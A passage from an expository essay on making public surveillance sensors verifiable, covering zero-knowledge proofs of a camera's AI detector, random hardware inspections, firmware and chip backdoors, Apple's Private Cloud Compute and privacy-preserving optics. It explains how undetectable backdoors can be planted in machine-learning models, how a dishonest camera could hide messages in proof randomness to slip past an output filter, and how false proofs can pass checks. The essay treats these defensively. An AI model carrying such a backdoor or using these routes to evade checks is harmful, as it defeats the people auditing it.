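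| Qu and colleagues | VGG-16, a larger image network | 12.6 seconds | 378 |
| Sanjaya and colleagues | VGG-16 | 20.6 seconds | 618 |
| Greiner and colleagues | A crop of a signed 33-megapixel picture | 6.6 minutes | 11,880 |

The 12.6-second result comes from *VerfCNN, Optimal Complexity zkSNARK for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Qu, Guo and colleagues, 2025). Its method is designed for convolutions, the operations that slide small filters across a picture in an image network. Generating a proof took about ten times as long as running VGG-16 on an ordinary processor, while general-purpose proof systems typically take more than a thousand times as long. But many cameras have a dedicated AI chip that runs such networks faster, so the gap would probably be wider on those cameras.

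Sanjaya and colleagues divided the network into five parts and proved them in parallel on a machine with 192 processor cores. This cut the proving time for VGG-16 from 67 seconds to 20.6 seconds. Generating the proof required 17 gigabytes of memory, compared with 11 gigabytes for AlexNet. The VGG-16 proof was about one megabyte and took less than a millisecond to check.

The company Polyhedra reports a much faster time of about 2.2 seconds for VGG-16 on a single processor core. Its test used pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of images 32 pixels square. A 12-megapixel picture has nearly 12,000 times as many pixels. AlexNet dates from 2012 and VGG-16 from 2014, and both classify single pictures. A good violence detector would probably use a newer network and compare several pictures.

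Most of this research also assumes that the weights are secret and that the person checking the proof knows the input, whereas people in the square would want to inspect the weights and keep the input secret. In the system Sanjaya and colleagues describe, for example, a customer sends a question to a company and wants proof that the company used the promised model. Hiding the picture should add little computation, because the prover already hides other large sets of numbers in the same way. Proving that the camera signed the hidden picture could add much more, as the 6.6 minutes for a signed crop suggest.

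Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, give several reasons why proving is so slow:

- AI chips are built for numbers of 8 or 16 bits, while proofs use numbers of 31 to about 256 bits.
- The prover has to account for every intermediate value in the network, and these can take up far more memory than the model.
- It also has to commit to these values, which means processing all of them again.
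- If they do not fit in the processor's memory, the prover has to keep moving them in and out.

A camera runs the same model all day, so the prover can save work by committing to the model's weights once and reusing that commitment. Faster hardware would also help, but Xia and colleagues found that only three of the 20 specialised hardware designs they reviewed had been tested on machine learning.

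Recent results with language models suggest that proving could keep getting faster. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) proved the output of a tiny language model, with a quarter of a million weights, in 14 seconds on a laptop, compared with a published time of 237 seconds for EZKL, an established tool. The company Attestable reports proving the output of a model with 31 billion weights at 53 tokens, or pieces of words, per second on one graphics processor. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* points out that the company has not published the total proving time or the memory needed. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined four AI vendors, found that none offered such proofs as a product, and concluded that the method still needs research.

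### Which pictures to prove, and where

The camera could send an alert immediately and the proof some seconds later, probably before the police arrived. The proof would protect people against invented alerts, but it would not show that the camera had reported every fight, because the camera would send no proof when it sent no alert.

Random checks could cover the quiet periods. The camera would commit to each picture and verdict when it produced them, and an outside group would later choose which ones the city had to prove. At 12.6 seconds per proof, one prover could handle about 6,860 of the nearly 2.6 million pictures taken each day. If the city had falsified one verdict in a thousand, the checks would catch at least one of them about 99.9% of the time. But a single false verdict may be enough to hide what happened to somebody, and the checks would catch it only about 0.3% of the time.

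These checks seriously weaken privacy. The prover needs the original picture, so a camera that is supposed to discard its pictures would have to keep them all until the group had made its choice.

The computer that makes the proof creates a similar problem, because the proof hides the picture from the checker but not from that computer. A camera on a pole does not contain 192 processor cores, so it would have to send its pictures to a server that makes the proof. ZK-SenseLM lets weak devices pass this work to a nearby gateway. If the city ran that server or gateway, it would receive the footage that the camera was supposed to withhold.

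Zero-knowledge proofs are much better suited to sensors that report less often. A device that reports once a minute whether a room is occupied has 60 seconds for each proof, and it can use a smaller network and a lower-resolution picture. It might eventually make the proof itself, so the picture would not have to leave the device.

### What a valid proof leaves open

Even an instant proof would not show where the picture came from. It would show only that some picture makes the model output "violence", and the prover could have used an old photograph or a drawing. The sensor therefore has to sign the picture, and the proof has to include a check of that signature. ZK-IMG and HyperVerITAS both assume a trustworthy camera that signs what it captures. Someone who extracted the signing key could sign a fabricated picture and generate a valid proof of the model's output for it.

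The proof also covers only the calculation that someone chose to prove. It would stay valid even if the same processor ran a second program that recognised faces or the radio sent out the original picture.

The proof could become a new way to leak information. Android limits a wake-word detection to 100 bytes, while the VGG-16 proof from Sanjaya and colleagues takes up about a million. The prover chooses the random numbers that hide the picture, so a dishonest camera might be able to choose them to encode a message. Because a proof looks random anyway, someone watching the network would have trouble detecting the message. An output valve that allowed only one bit would have to block the proof or make a large exception for it. Smaller proofs would reduce the problem. Hasan and colleagues use a type that takes up only about 128 bytes, although it relies on a trusted party to set up the system.

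If the weights were secret, outsiders could not examine the model, which would weaken the evidence further, as it does for VECODI's signature. The vendor of a public sensor would need to publish the weights so that anyone could recompute the commitment.

### When a false statement passes

In the example with one neuron, the checker chose t = 10 only after the prover had sent q. If the prover had known t in advance, it could have prepared a false q that gave the right answer at that point. A camera cannot exchange messages separately with everyone who might check it. Most systems therefore use the Fiat-Shamir transformation, in which the prover calculates each challenge, such as t, by hashing the messages so far. The hash should be as unpredictable as a random choice.

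Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed in *How to Prove False Statements* (2025) that this can fail in GKR, a widely used type of proof that works through a calculation layer by layer with sumcheck and suits neural networks well. For any hash function the designers chose, they could construct constraints that let them prove something false. They could also rewrite the constraints of an existing calculation so that it still gave the same results but let them "prove" any output they liked.

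The attacker has to control how the constraints are written, and in the square the vendor would write them. The vendor could write constraints that give the right answer for every test picture but still let it prove that a peaceful scene was violent. Testing the detector would not reveal this, so someone would have to examine the constraints.

The earlier security arguments had treated the hash function as perfectly random, a common assumption in cryptography that had rarely caused trouble outside examples designed to fail. The attack needs specially written constraints and does not break every existing proof. Sanjaya and colleagues, whose own system uses GKR with Fiat-Shamir, describe a safeguard that limits the number of layers so that the calculation being proved is too shallow to contain the hash function and the commitment scheme. They assume that the proof systems they built on already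 respect this limit, and add that dividing a network into parts lets each part meet it separately.

Ordinary programming mistakes are a more common danger. In *SoK: What Don't We Know?* (2024), Stefanos Chaliasos and colleagues studied 141 vulnerabilities in real proof systems. Most were in the constraints, and about 96% of those came from leaving out a necessary constraint. In the one-neuron detector, a programmer might forget to require that y − 6 is in the table. Every honest alarm would still produce a valid proof, so normal use would not expose the mistake, but a dishonest prover could also prove an alarm for a dark, empty picture.

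Missing constraints are hard to notice because they let the system accept proofs it should reject, while most tests check that it accepts valid ones. Developers can look for them with automated tools, formal verification and outside audits. Each new layer type or shortcut in a neural network needs its own constraints, so changes that make the prover faster may also require a new review.

Sometimes it is unclear what a proof system is supposed to guarantee. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examined zkCNN, the image-network system that Sanjaya and colleagues sped up. Its designers defined security for single predictions, but not for their proof that a model reaches a stated accuracy. A proof of accuracy could help a school learn how often an aggression detector mistakes laughter for a fight, but without a security definition, nobody can say precisely what the proof rules out.

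Balan and colleagues found no widely adopted standard for zero-knowledge proofs, partly because the methods keep changing, although some drafts exist. A city could require the vendor to publish the constraints and the checking program along with the model. Specialists could then look for missing constraints, and anyone could run the checking program on an ordinary computer.

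## Open firmware and hardware that the public can inspect

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a published model produced an alert, and an attestation can identify the software on a chip. Neither can show what else is inside the camera's housing, so someone has to open it and look. In *The importance of full-stack openness and verifiability* (September 2025), Vitalik Buterin proposed that devices monitoring public places be open source, output only limited data and delete the rest. He also proposed giving everyone a legal right to pick one at random and take it apart.

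Buterin's inspectors would take a device that is already monitoring people and examine it. An ordinary audit examines a unit that the vendor supplies or that researchers buy, as they did with the Halo 3C.

### How many cameras to open

Suppose a fraction p of a city's cameras have been altered and inspectors open n cameras chosen at random. Each choice misses the altered ones with probability 1 − p, so:

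chance of finding at least one altered camera = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of cameras altered | 10 inspections | 30 inspections | 100 inspections | 300 inspections |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

As a rule of thumb, inspectors need to open about 3/p cameras to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that has been altered, where p is the fraction of cameras altered. This rule assumes a very large number of cameras. In a city with 500 cameras, five of them altered, inspectors would need to open 225, which is fewer than the roughly 300 the rule gives but still almost half the cameras.

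Clean results from random inspections are therefore strong evidence that a vendor has not shipped dishonest firmware to everyone, but weak evidence that a city has not altered one camera outside a union office. If inspectors opened five of the 500 cameras every month, their chance of finding the altered one would be 1% in any month, about 11% over a year and 45% over five years, assuming the city left it altered all that time. Letting people name a particular camera they are worried about, as well as choosing others at random, would help.

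The calculation also holds only if inspectors recognise an altered camera when they open it. If they notice only half of the alterations, p falls by half. If 10% of cameras were altered, they would then need 59 inspections instead of 29 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The inspectors also need a complete list of cameras to draw from, and they have to reach the chosen camera before the city can swap it.

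### Six things to compare

Inspectors need to know what an unaltered camera contains to recognise an altered one. This takes a series of comparisons, and a failure in any one of them can invalidate the others.

| Link | What an inspector compares | What the comparison can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The published code with the promised limits | A flaw or hidden function that reviewers overlook |
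| Reproducible build | A file compiled independently with the vendor's file | A dishonest compiler, or dishonest source code |
| Installed file | The contents of the camera's storage with the published file | Software in other chips, and later updates |
| Model weights | The model in the camera with the published one | A backdoor added during training |
| Circuit board | The parts and wiring with the published design | A part that does more than its label indicates |
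| Chip | The silicon with the published design | Changes too small to see |

Compiling the same code twice often gives two different files, which makes it harder to check that a sensor's firmware was built from the published code. Build tools tend to record the date, folder names and the order in which they read files. Developers have to remove these details or keep them constant before a mismatch can count as evidence that the firmware came from different code.

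### Clean source code, dishonest program

Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* explained why reading source code is not enough to rule out a backdoor. A compiler, the program that turns source code into a runnable file, could add a backdoor whenever it compiled the login program. It could also add this same behaviour whenever it compiled a new version of itself. The source code of both programs would then look clean, but recompiling them would not remove the backdoor. A reproducible build would not expose it, because everyone who used that compiler would get the same compromised file.

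David A. Wheeler published a reply in 2005 and developed it in his 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. The checker first compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler. This produces a new compiler that should behave as the source code describes, but its bytes will differ from the original's because a different compiler produced it. The checker then uses the new compiler to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the resulting file should match it exactly. To escape detection, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways. Wheeler demonstrated the method on GCC, a widely used compiler, so a careful auditor can now test for Thompson's attack. The test does not cover the chips that run the compilers.

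The source code itself can also be malicious. In March 2024, Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logging in to a test machine remotely took about half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ Utils, a free compression tool that many Linux systems include. The backdoor would have let someone with a particular secret key run commands on affected servers. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years earning the trust of the project's maintainer before adding the backdoor.

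The backdoor had reached mainly test versions of Linux distributions, which quickly went back to older releases. Part of it was in the packaged releases but not in the public code repository, where reviewers usually look. Anyone who faithfully compiled the packaged release would have reproduced the backdoor. Comparing the package with the repository would have revealed a difference, although packages often differ from their repositories for innocent reasons.

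The camera over the square would probably contain dozens of such third-party components. Publishing the camera's source code would let people look for a backdoor, but they might miss it. The source code of xz was also public, and one engineer found its backdoor because he was curious about a delay.

### Apple's public list of software

A transparency log helps with a different danger, that the operator shows auditors one version and runs another. Apple uses one in Private Cloud Compute, a service announced in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. The servers have to decrypt each request to answer it, so users need some reason to believe that the servers do not keep or share it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the procedure:

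1. Apple adds the measurements of all the code that runs on the servers to a public log. Nobody can remove an entry without detection.
2. Each server attests to the software it is running.
3. The user's phone compares the attestation with the log, and encrypts the request only for servers whose software is listed.
4. Apple publishes the software within 90 days of listing it, or once the relevant software updates are available, if that is sooner.

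Apple could still write a secret version, but customers' phones would not send it any data. Apple could also be dishonest about what a listed version does, and that version might run for up to 90 days before outsiders could examine it. The log would permanently record that the version had existed.

Like a narrow sensor, the servers also limit what they send out. They have no remote login for administrators and no general-purpose logging, and only specified, audited logs and metrics can leave. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) called the overall design excellent but pointed out that, because of this restriction, Apple's engineers might not notice when incoming data no longer resembles the training data and the model gets worse. A violence detector that reported only alerts would have the same problem.

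In October 2024 Apple released tools that let anyone with a suitable Mac run the server software in a virtual machine, check the log and look for flaws. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* offers up to $1 million for a remote attack that takes full control of the software, and up to $250,000 for one that reaches a user's request data outside the protected system. A city could set up a similar program fairly easily. Paying for reports gives skilled people a reason to read the code, an incentive that xz lacked.

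### What Apple keeps closed

Apple publishes source code only for selected components, including the code that creates and checks attestations and the program that filters logs. The licence limits how that source code can be used. Researchers have to work out most of the rest from the compiled files. The research tools run demonstration models, so researchers can see how the software handles a request but not how the models that serve customers behave.

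The hardware is even less open. Before Apple released any code, Trail of Bits warned that the custom, proprietary technology would make outside audits significantly harder. It also warned that attestation offers users limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the keys. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing it, and checks the server again at the data centre while an independent observer monitors the process. It does not let the public choose a server and open it. Apple also publishes a quarterly report from an outside auditor on how it prepares and protects the servers, but the auditor gives no opinion on the AI services themselves.

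On 8 June 2026, Apple announced that it was extending the system to Google's data centres. The servers there use Nvidia graphics processors and Intel's TDX, which TEE.fail and DDRop defeated through physical access. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that the design does not rely on such technology alone. Attestation for components that could leak users' data depends on at least two independent vendors, so one stolen key should not be enough to forge it. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the hardware. It planned to phase in all the protections over the summer.

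Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) report in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that, for the extension, Google and Apple also built an open-source version of the software that runs underneath the protected virtual machines. Apple still decides which software its customers' devices will trust.

With Private Cloud Compute, the user's phone checks the server's software before sending any data, and can withhold the data if that software is not listed in the log. A person walking across the square can't withhold their image from a camera in this way. For them, a log can only make dishonest software easier to discover afterwards, unless the camera's own hardware blocks unlisted versions from starting.

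### A backdoor in the model

An inspector can confirm that the model in the camera matches the published file, but may not be able to tell whether the trainer hid a backdoor in that file. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved two results in which a dishonest trainer delivers a model that performs normally. The trainer can then use a secret key to alter almost any input slightly and change the model's answer.

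The first result applies to any model but assumes the inspector can only submit inputs and see the answers. The backdoor uses a digital signature, so finding an input that triggers it would be as hard as forging the signature. Someone who could read the model's code might notice the part that checks signatures.

The second result is more troubling for open audit because it holds even when the inspector can see everything, including the weights and the training data. The trainer plants a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. Telling the resulting model from an honest one would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. But the proof covers a simple kind of model built on randomly chosen features, not the deep networks in modern cameras. It also shows only that undetectable backdoors can exist, not that any vendor has planted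 one.

Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) later extended the result to deep networks by also assuming that the trainer delivers the network scrambled with a powerful kind of cryptography. An auditor could refuse a model in that form. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser and other colleagues (2024) showed how to remove some backdoors without finding them, but their guarantees hold only when the correct answers follow certain simple mathematical patterns, and nobody has shown that the method works for recognising a fight.

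A more practical defence is to control the training. The vendor could publish the data and the training code, and take its random numbers from a public source that it cannot influence, such as a lottery drawn after it has committed to everything else. Others could then repeat the training and compare results. This would be expensive for a large model, and small differences between processors can make an exact match difficult.

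Such a backdoor mostly threatens the accuracy of the camera's alerts. A person who knew the key might make a fight look peaceful to the detector, or the reverse. The backdoor would not let them get pictures past a cap on the camera's output.

### The second microphone

In February 2019, Google announced that the Nest Guard, the hub of a home alarm system on sale since 2017, would start responding to voice commands. This surprised buyers because the published specifications had never mentioned a microphone. Google called the omission an error and said the microphone stayed off unless users enabled it. The Halo 3C's specification sheet did list its two microphones.

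Checking software from a distance could not reliably find an undeclared microphone. If the camera's main processor controlled the microphone, reading the source code might reveal its driver. But if the microphone had its own small processor, memory and radio, and shared only the camera's power supply, every attestation and proof from the declared computer would still be valid, as with the second processing board that Winkler and Rinner warned about.

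Watching the network would not help much either, because the second microphone could use a separate connection or save the sound for someone to collect instead of transmitting it. A radio scan could detect a transmitter only while it was active. An inspector who opens the housing can find the extra parts whether they are on or off.

The inspector would need a published parts list, a drawing of the board and close photographs of both sides. Modern microphones are only a few millimetres across, but they need electrical connections and usually a small opening for sound. X-rays can show wiring between the layers of the board and objects inside sealed parts. The work is best suited to people with some training, but a university club could probably learn it.

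An inspector can have a complete parts list and still not know everything a device can sense. Yan Michalevsky, Dan Boneh and Gabi Nakibly showed in *Gyrophone* (2014) that the motion sensor in a phone picks up enough vibration from nearby speech to reveal some information about the speaker and the words. Recognition from the sensor was far less accurate than from a microphone, but an inspector should still ask why a camera bolted to a pole contains a motion sensor and how often the camera's software can read it.

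### Looking through the back of a chip

A board can match its drawing while one of its chips differs from the design. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) gives the example of memory cards that Huang had dissolved in acid. The cards were labelled with the same brand and capacity but contained a wide variety of chips.

Andrew "bunnie" Huang, a hardware engineer, worked with Edward Snowden on whether people can trust their devices under state surveillance. One result was Precursor, a pocket device for keeping secrets. Its processor runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the owner can configure, so the owner can compile the processor from published source code. Planting a backdoor in the processor would be hard for the factory, because the processor's layout doesn't exist yet when the chip is made. A similar argument supports using old processors in warhead inspection.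 However, the FPGA is still proprietary, and a processor built this way is slower and uses more power than the same design made directly in silicon.

Huang then looked for a way to check finished chips. An electron microscope can show individual transistors, but only after someone strips away the layers above them, which destroys the chip. One X-ray technique leaves the chip intact but needs a light source the size of a building, so the owner would have to send the chip there and trust everyone who handled it on the way back.

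Huang's own method uses the fact that silicon becomes transparent to infrared light at wavelengths between about 1,000 and 1,100 nanometres. Ordinary camera sensors can still detect some of that light without the filter that normally blocks it. The inspector shines infrared light through the back of the chip and photographs what the lowest layer of metal reflects. At 1,000 nanometres the signal is about 100 times weaker than in ordinary photography, so an exposure can take several seconds. Huang used modified consumer cameras, whereas an earlier team had taken such pictures with a machine costing roughly a million dollars.

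The chip can stay on its board during inspection and keep working afterwards. That would make inspecting a city's cameras cheaper, because a camera that passed could go back on its pole.

Each pixel in Huang's sample images covers about 1.1 to 1.9 microns. A logic gate made with 28-nanometre technology is about 0.8 microns tall, so the images cannot show individual gates. They do show the number and size of the main blocks, such as memories and converters. An inspector can also use them to estimate the size of a memory to within a few rows or columns.

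The method works only if the back of the chip is exposed. This is common in phones, but a vendor could prevent inspection by choosing a plastic package. The silicon matters too. An earlier post on Huang's blog, where bunniestudios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026) also appears, reports that Intel's chips seem much more opaque at these wavelengths than those from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer.

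### Changes too small to photograph

In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), Georg Becker and colleagues described a way to tamper with a chip without changing its shape. Manufacturers add traces of other elements, called dopants, to control how each transistor behaves. The researchers altered only the dopants in a design based on Intel's random number generator. The change would have made its secret keys guessable, but the generator still passed its built-in test. An attacker would need control over the chip's manufacture.

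Huang accepts that his method cannot detect such a change and says that most other methods, including electron microscopy, would also miss it. He may be too pessimistic about electron microscopy. In *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014), Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues showed that an electron microscope can reveal altered dopants once the chip is stripped down to the right layer. Inspectors could destroy a few chips to check them this way, but they would again be relying on a sample.

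Huang proposes combining infrared images of the chip with tests that the chip runs on itself. A compromised chip can fake the test results, but only with extra circuits. Designers could make the correct result depend on enough of the chip's internal state that these circuits would be large enough to photograph. He roughly estimates that a few bits of state would be enough at 28 nanometres, but he did not build such a chip to test this.

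Hidden memory is a better-studied case. If nobody inspects the silicon, a designer could add several kilobytes that software would almost certainly never find. The extra memory would not change the size of the chip, and normal variation between chips would mask the power it used. Infrared imaging rules out extra memory blocks, because even the smallest block is huge compared with the resolution of the image. According to Huang on bunniestudios, somebody with unusual access to the factory could still add a row to an existing block, which could hide at most a few dozen bytes. In a 22-nanometre chip, an infrared image would probably reveal the extra row, but Huang cannot rule out that a clever designer could make it too small to notice.

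A few dozen bytes could hold a stolen signing key or a short list of people, though not a picture. For example, 36 bytes would be enough to identify eight people at 33 bits each.

### A mostly open chip

Huang's recent chip, the Baochip-1x, is designed for this kind of inspection. According to bunniestudios' *Baochip-1x*, he could afford to make it because the company Crossbar let him put his own processor cores in unused space on a security chip it was developing. His main core is derived from the one in Precursor. The design of everything that computes on data is public, and the number of memory blocks in the infrared images matches the number in the source code.

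Crowd Supply's *Dabao Evaluation Board for Baochip-1x* advertises a small board built around the chip as inspectable from the silicon to the software. CNX Software's *Dabao board features open-source hardware Baochip-1x RISC-V MCU (Crowdfunding)* (2026) gives a starting price of $9.50, so cost is not the main obstacle to using such a chip in a sensor. The article also notes that none of the popular boards it compared, such as the Raspberry Pi Pico 2 and the Arduino Nano 33 IoT, has a chip that is both open in design and open to infrared inspection.

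Some of the chip remains closed, including the framework of its internal data bus, the USB circuitry, the voltage regulators and the external connections. Huang compares these parts to wires, because whatever goes in at one end should come out unchanged at the other. Outsiders can test that, but he concedes that they cannot definitively rule out a backdoor. The comparison is less reassuring for a narrow sensor than for a calculator, because a wire that delivers every bit correctly could also send a copy somewhere else, and a camera's pictures would travel through the bus and the USB port.

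The silicon also contains the proprietary Arm processor that Crossbar chose for its own version, but the Baochip-1x uses Huang's core instead. An inspector could see the Arm processor in an image, but would need other evidence that it was switched off.

Publishing the chip's design has already drawn useful criticism that buyers of a closed chip would probably never have heard. A reader who had studied the design commented on Huang's post that the circuit for AES, a standard form of encryption, appeared to use a protection that researchers had shown to be insecure in 2005, which might let someone nearby learn a key from the chip's physical emissions. Huang replied that he had not designed or reviewed that part and that the criticism could well be right, and he pointed to a software defence of his own. Crossbar later published a response defending its choices.

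Official certification tends to discourage open designs. Bunniestudios reports that under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, a flaw counts as less serious if it is harder to find and exploit. Publishing the source code can therefore lower a chip's score. Banks and governments usually buy only certified chips, so manufacturers keep their designs secret. A city that followed normal purchasing rules might reject the chip that is easier to inspect.

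The Baochip-1x could not run the camera's violence detector. It has two megabytes of working memory and four of permanent storage, too little for even one uncompressed 12-megapixel picture. It could hold the signing key and act as the simple output valve that Polack and colleagues propose, while a larger, less open processor behind it runs the model.

Huang designed his method for people who own a device, hold their own keys and trust nobody else, least of all the vendor. He contrasts this with most security chips, which keep secrets from their owners and prioritize tamper resistance over inspection. The camera over the square has to resist tampering by the city, which can take it down at any time, and still open for an inspector whom the city may not want there. A housing with a tamper switch that erases the signing key would meet both needs if the inspector resealed the camera and publicly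 registered a new key after each visit. The city could still break the seal and call it an accident, so someone would have to count how often that happened.

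## Cameras that remove detail before software reads the image

A sealed housing makes tampering easier to notice, but the camera inside still records the full picture and relies on software to withhold it. Some researchers instead use lenses, masks and printed layers that remove detail from the light before it reaches the sensor, so software cannot leak a face that the sensor never recorded.

### Scrambling and discarding

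This works only if the optics discard the detail. Optics that merely scramble it leave a puzzle that a computer can solve. Suppose two patches of a scene have brightness a = 5 and b = 3, and the optics mix them into two readings:

a + b = 8

a + 2b = 11

Subtracting the first reading from the second gives b = 3, and so a = 5, even though neither reading looks like the scene. If the optics deliver only the first reading, a and b could be 5 and 3, 4 and 4, or 1 and 7, and no algorithm can determine which pair is right.

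Lian, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Imaging for Privacy-Preserving Visual Sensing*, extend this reasoning to whole pictures. They split a scene into independent patterns and show that the information reaching the sensor, in bits, is at most:

Σ ½ log₂(1 + sᵢ²Pᵢ / σ²)

Here sᵢ is how strongly the optics transmit pattern i, Pᵢ is the pattern's strength in the scene, and σ² is the sensor's noise. A pattern that arrives 15 times as strong as the noise contributes at most 2 bits, and a pattern that the optics block contributes none. Anyone who knows how fixed optics work can recover whatever the optics preserve, but nobody, including the owner, can recover what they remove. A narrow sensor needs this permanent loss, although it is a drawback for someone who may need the footage later.

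### Layers that pass only the digit 2

Aydogan Ozcan's laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, built a camera that removes detail depending on the object in view. *To image, or not to image* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes its three thin printed layers, placed one behind another. Each layer is a grid of 120 by 120 small areas that delay light by different amounts as it passes through. The delayed waves overlap, reinforcing each other in some places and cancelling in others.

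A computer chose the delays by training on handwritten digits. When the digit was a 2, training rewarded an output that resembled the input. For every other digit, it penalised resemblance to the input or to a 2, and pushed the output towards random speckle. The finished layers form a picture of a 2 but scatter the light from other digits. They need a light source, but no other power and no software.

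In simulation, the team tested the design on 10,000 digits not used in training. The 2s came through clearly and the rest turned to speckle, even 3s and 8s, which share many strokes with a 2. A larger version imaged nine digits at once and showed only the 2s. For a much smaller physical test, the team 3D-printed the layers and 12 digits, three of them 2s, and lit them with terahertz radiation, which has a far longer wavelength than visible light. The results closely matched the simulation. According to eeNews Europe's *AI designed smart camera selectively images objects*, the team also designed a version that showed one type of clothing, such as trousers, and erased others.

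It may be too strong to call the other digits "erased". Bai and colleagues measured erasure by the correlation between output and input, which is a weaker test than training a neural network to recover the digit from the speckle. On average, the other digits still delivered about 74% as much light to the output as the 2s with three layers, and about 65% with five, in patterns that depended on the digit. The team suggests recording only when the output is bright enough. This would help if the 2s and the other digits rarely overlap in brightness, but in a real product the threshold might be another setting that software could change.

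The camera also needs coherent light of a single wavelength, such as laser light, which the sunlight and street lamps in a public square don't provide. *Coherence Awareness in Diffractive Neural Networks* (Kleiner, Michaeli and Michaeli, 2024) found that the degree of coherence has a dramatic effect on such layers, but not on ordinary lenses. Visible light also has a much shorter wavelength, so for green light the same design would need features about 0.3 micrometres wide on layers about 15 micrometres apart.

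Researchers have made progress on both problems. *Super-resolution image projection over an extended depth of field* (2025) cites work on making multi-layer processors for visible light at the scale of a silicon wafer. *Large-scale nonlinear optical computing with incoherent light via linear diffractive systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also from Ozcan's laboratory, describes layers designed for incoherent light and tested with an ordinary liquid crystal display. That system calculates mathematical functions of a number encoded on the display and does not view a scene. *Broadband, compact, and training-free optical processors for parallel image classification* (2026) describes a silver processor 40 micrometres across, which still sorts handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. None of these experiments shows layers that can distinguish human actions in an everyday scene.

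### A lens that hides faces but keeps actions

Research on recognising actions has gone further with a less selective approach, using a lens that distorts the whole image. In *PrivHAR*, Hinojosa, Marquez and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated lens together with two neural networks. One network learned to recognise actions in the distorted video, while the other learned to detect private attributes such as a visible face, skin colour or nudity. The training adjusted the lens to help the first network and hinder the second.

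They tested it on 515 video clips from a collection covering 51 actions, using two action recognisers, RubiksNet and the older C3D:

| Simulated camera | Recogniser | Actions recognised |
|---|---|---:|
| Ordinary | RubiksNet | 85.2% |
| PrivHAR lens | RubiksNet | 73.8% |
| Ordinary | C3D | 71.1% |
| PrivHAR lens | C3D | 63.3% |
| Out-of-focus lens | C3D | 62.1% |
| 16 by 16 pixels | C3D | 48.3% |

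The lens therefore lowered accuracy by about 8 to 11 percentage points. C3D recognised actions barely better with this lens than with an out-of-focus one, although this lens hid more.

In the test of private attributes, the best attacker using distorted video scored 66.5% on average, about the same as the 67.6% expected from guessing. But an attacker with undistorted video scored only 76.1%, so the test provides limited evidence that the lens hides these attributes. Face recognition is a better test. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best system scored 0.68 after retraining on distorted faces. Hinojosa and colleagues call this close to random, but it could still help someone narrow down a short list of suspects.

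Their physical prototype used a deformable mirror that could reproduce only a simpler version of the lens, and they tested it on jumping, clapping, punching and brushing hair. In the earlier *Privacy-Preserving Action Recognition using Coded Aperture Videos*, Wang, Vineet and colleagues (2019) replaced the lens with a coded aperture, a mask with a known pattern of openings in front of the sensor, and recognised actions from changes between frames. They called their simulated results promising and their results on real video "mixed".

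### What attackers have recovered

An image can look meaningless to a person and still contain information about a face. *Privacy Blur* (2025) reports that common blurring software retains almost all of this information, and that the blur can be approximately reversed. Pixelation does lose information if the blocks are large enough.

Even then, a model trained on faces can guess the missing detail well. *Privacy-preserving Optics for Enhancing Protection in Face De-identification* (2024), on which Hinojosa also worked, tested an AI image-restoration model on 16-by-16-pixel pictures of faces. The model recovered people's identities with high accuracy, but failed on pictures taken through the team's own optimised lens. Its success on the small pictures is not very surprising, because a colour picture of that size usually holds 6,144 bits, far more than the 33 needed to identify someone. In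 a wide view of a public square at the same resolution, though, a whole person might fill less than one pixel.

An attacker may be able to identify people without reconstructing the original image. In *Lensless Gaze Is Not Private by Default*, Vimalkanth and Mitra (2026) simulated an eye-tracking camera that uses a coded optic instead of a lens and produces unrecognisable images. A neural network given labelled examples from 36 people identified them in new images 96.7% of the time, compared with 97.7% for the original pictures. However, the examples came from the same recordings as the new images, and six simple measurements of position and brightness were enough to reach 95.5%. The result is therefore strong evidence against judging privacy by how an image looks, though only weak evidence that the camera's images would identify someone on another day.

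Designers have responded by changing the optics for every picture. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) calls inversion a critical vulnerability of fixed designs and describes changing optics as the response. *Encryption and Authentication with a Lensless Camera Based on a Programmable Mask* (2025) found that attackers could get recognisable images from a camera with a fixed mask, and that varying the mask prevented this. Lian and colleagues randomly changed the distortion in every frame and encrypted a record of each setting. Someone with the right settings could restore faces well enough for a recognition system to score 0.91. The best attacker without them scored 0.67, counting only the pictures in which software could find a face.

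This answer suits a landlord who may need evidence of damage, the researchers' example. It offers much less protection against the operator of a narrow sensor, because whoever holds the settings can recover every face. A computer also controls the programmable part, so a city could switch the distortion off, as the researchers did to take their clear reference pictures.

Another approach is to record less. *Pre-capture Privacy via Adaptive Single-Pixel Imaging* (2024) assumed that an attacker had all the data from a camera with one light detector. The designers trained a reconstruction program alongside the camera, and it recovered faces better than the three other methods they tried. They therefore consider it a reliable test of how much the camera hides, although a stronger method could still appear.

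### Erasing people in software

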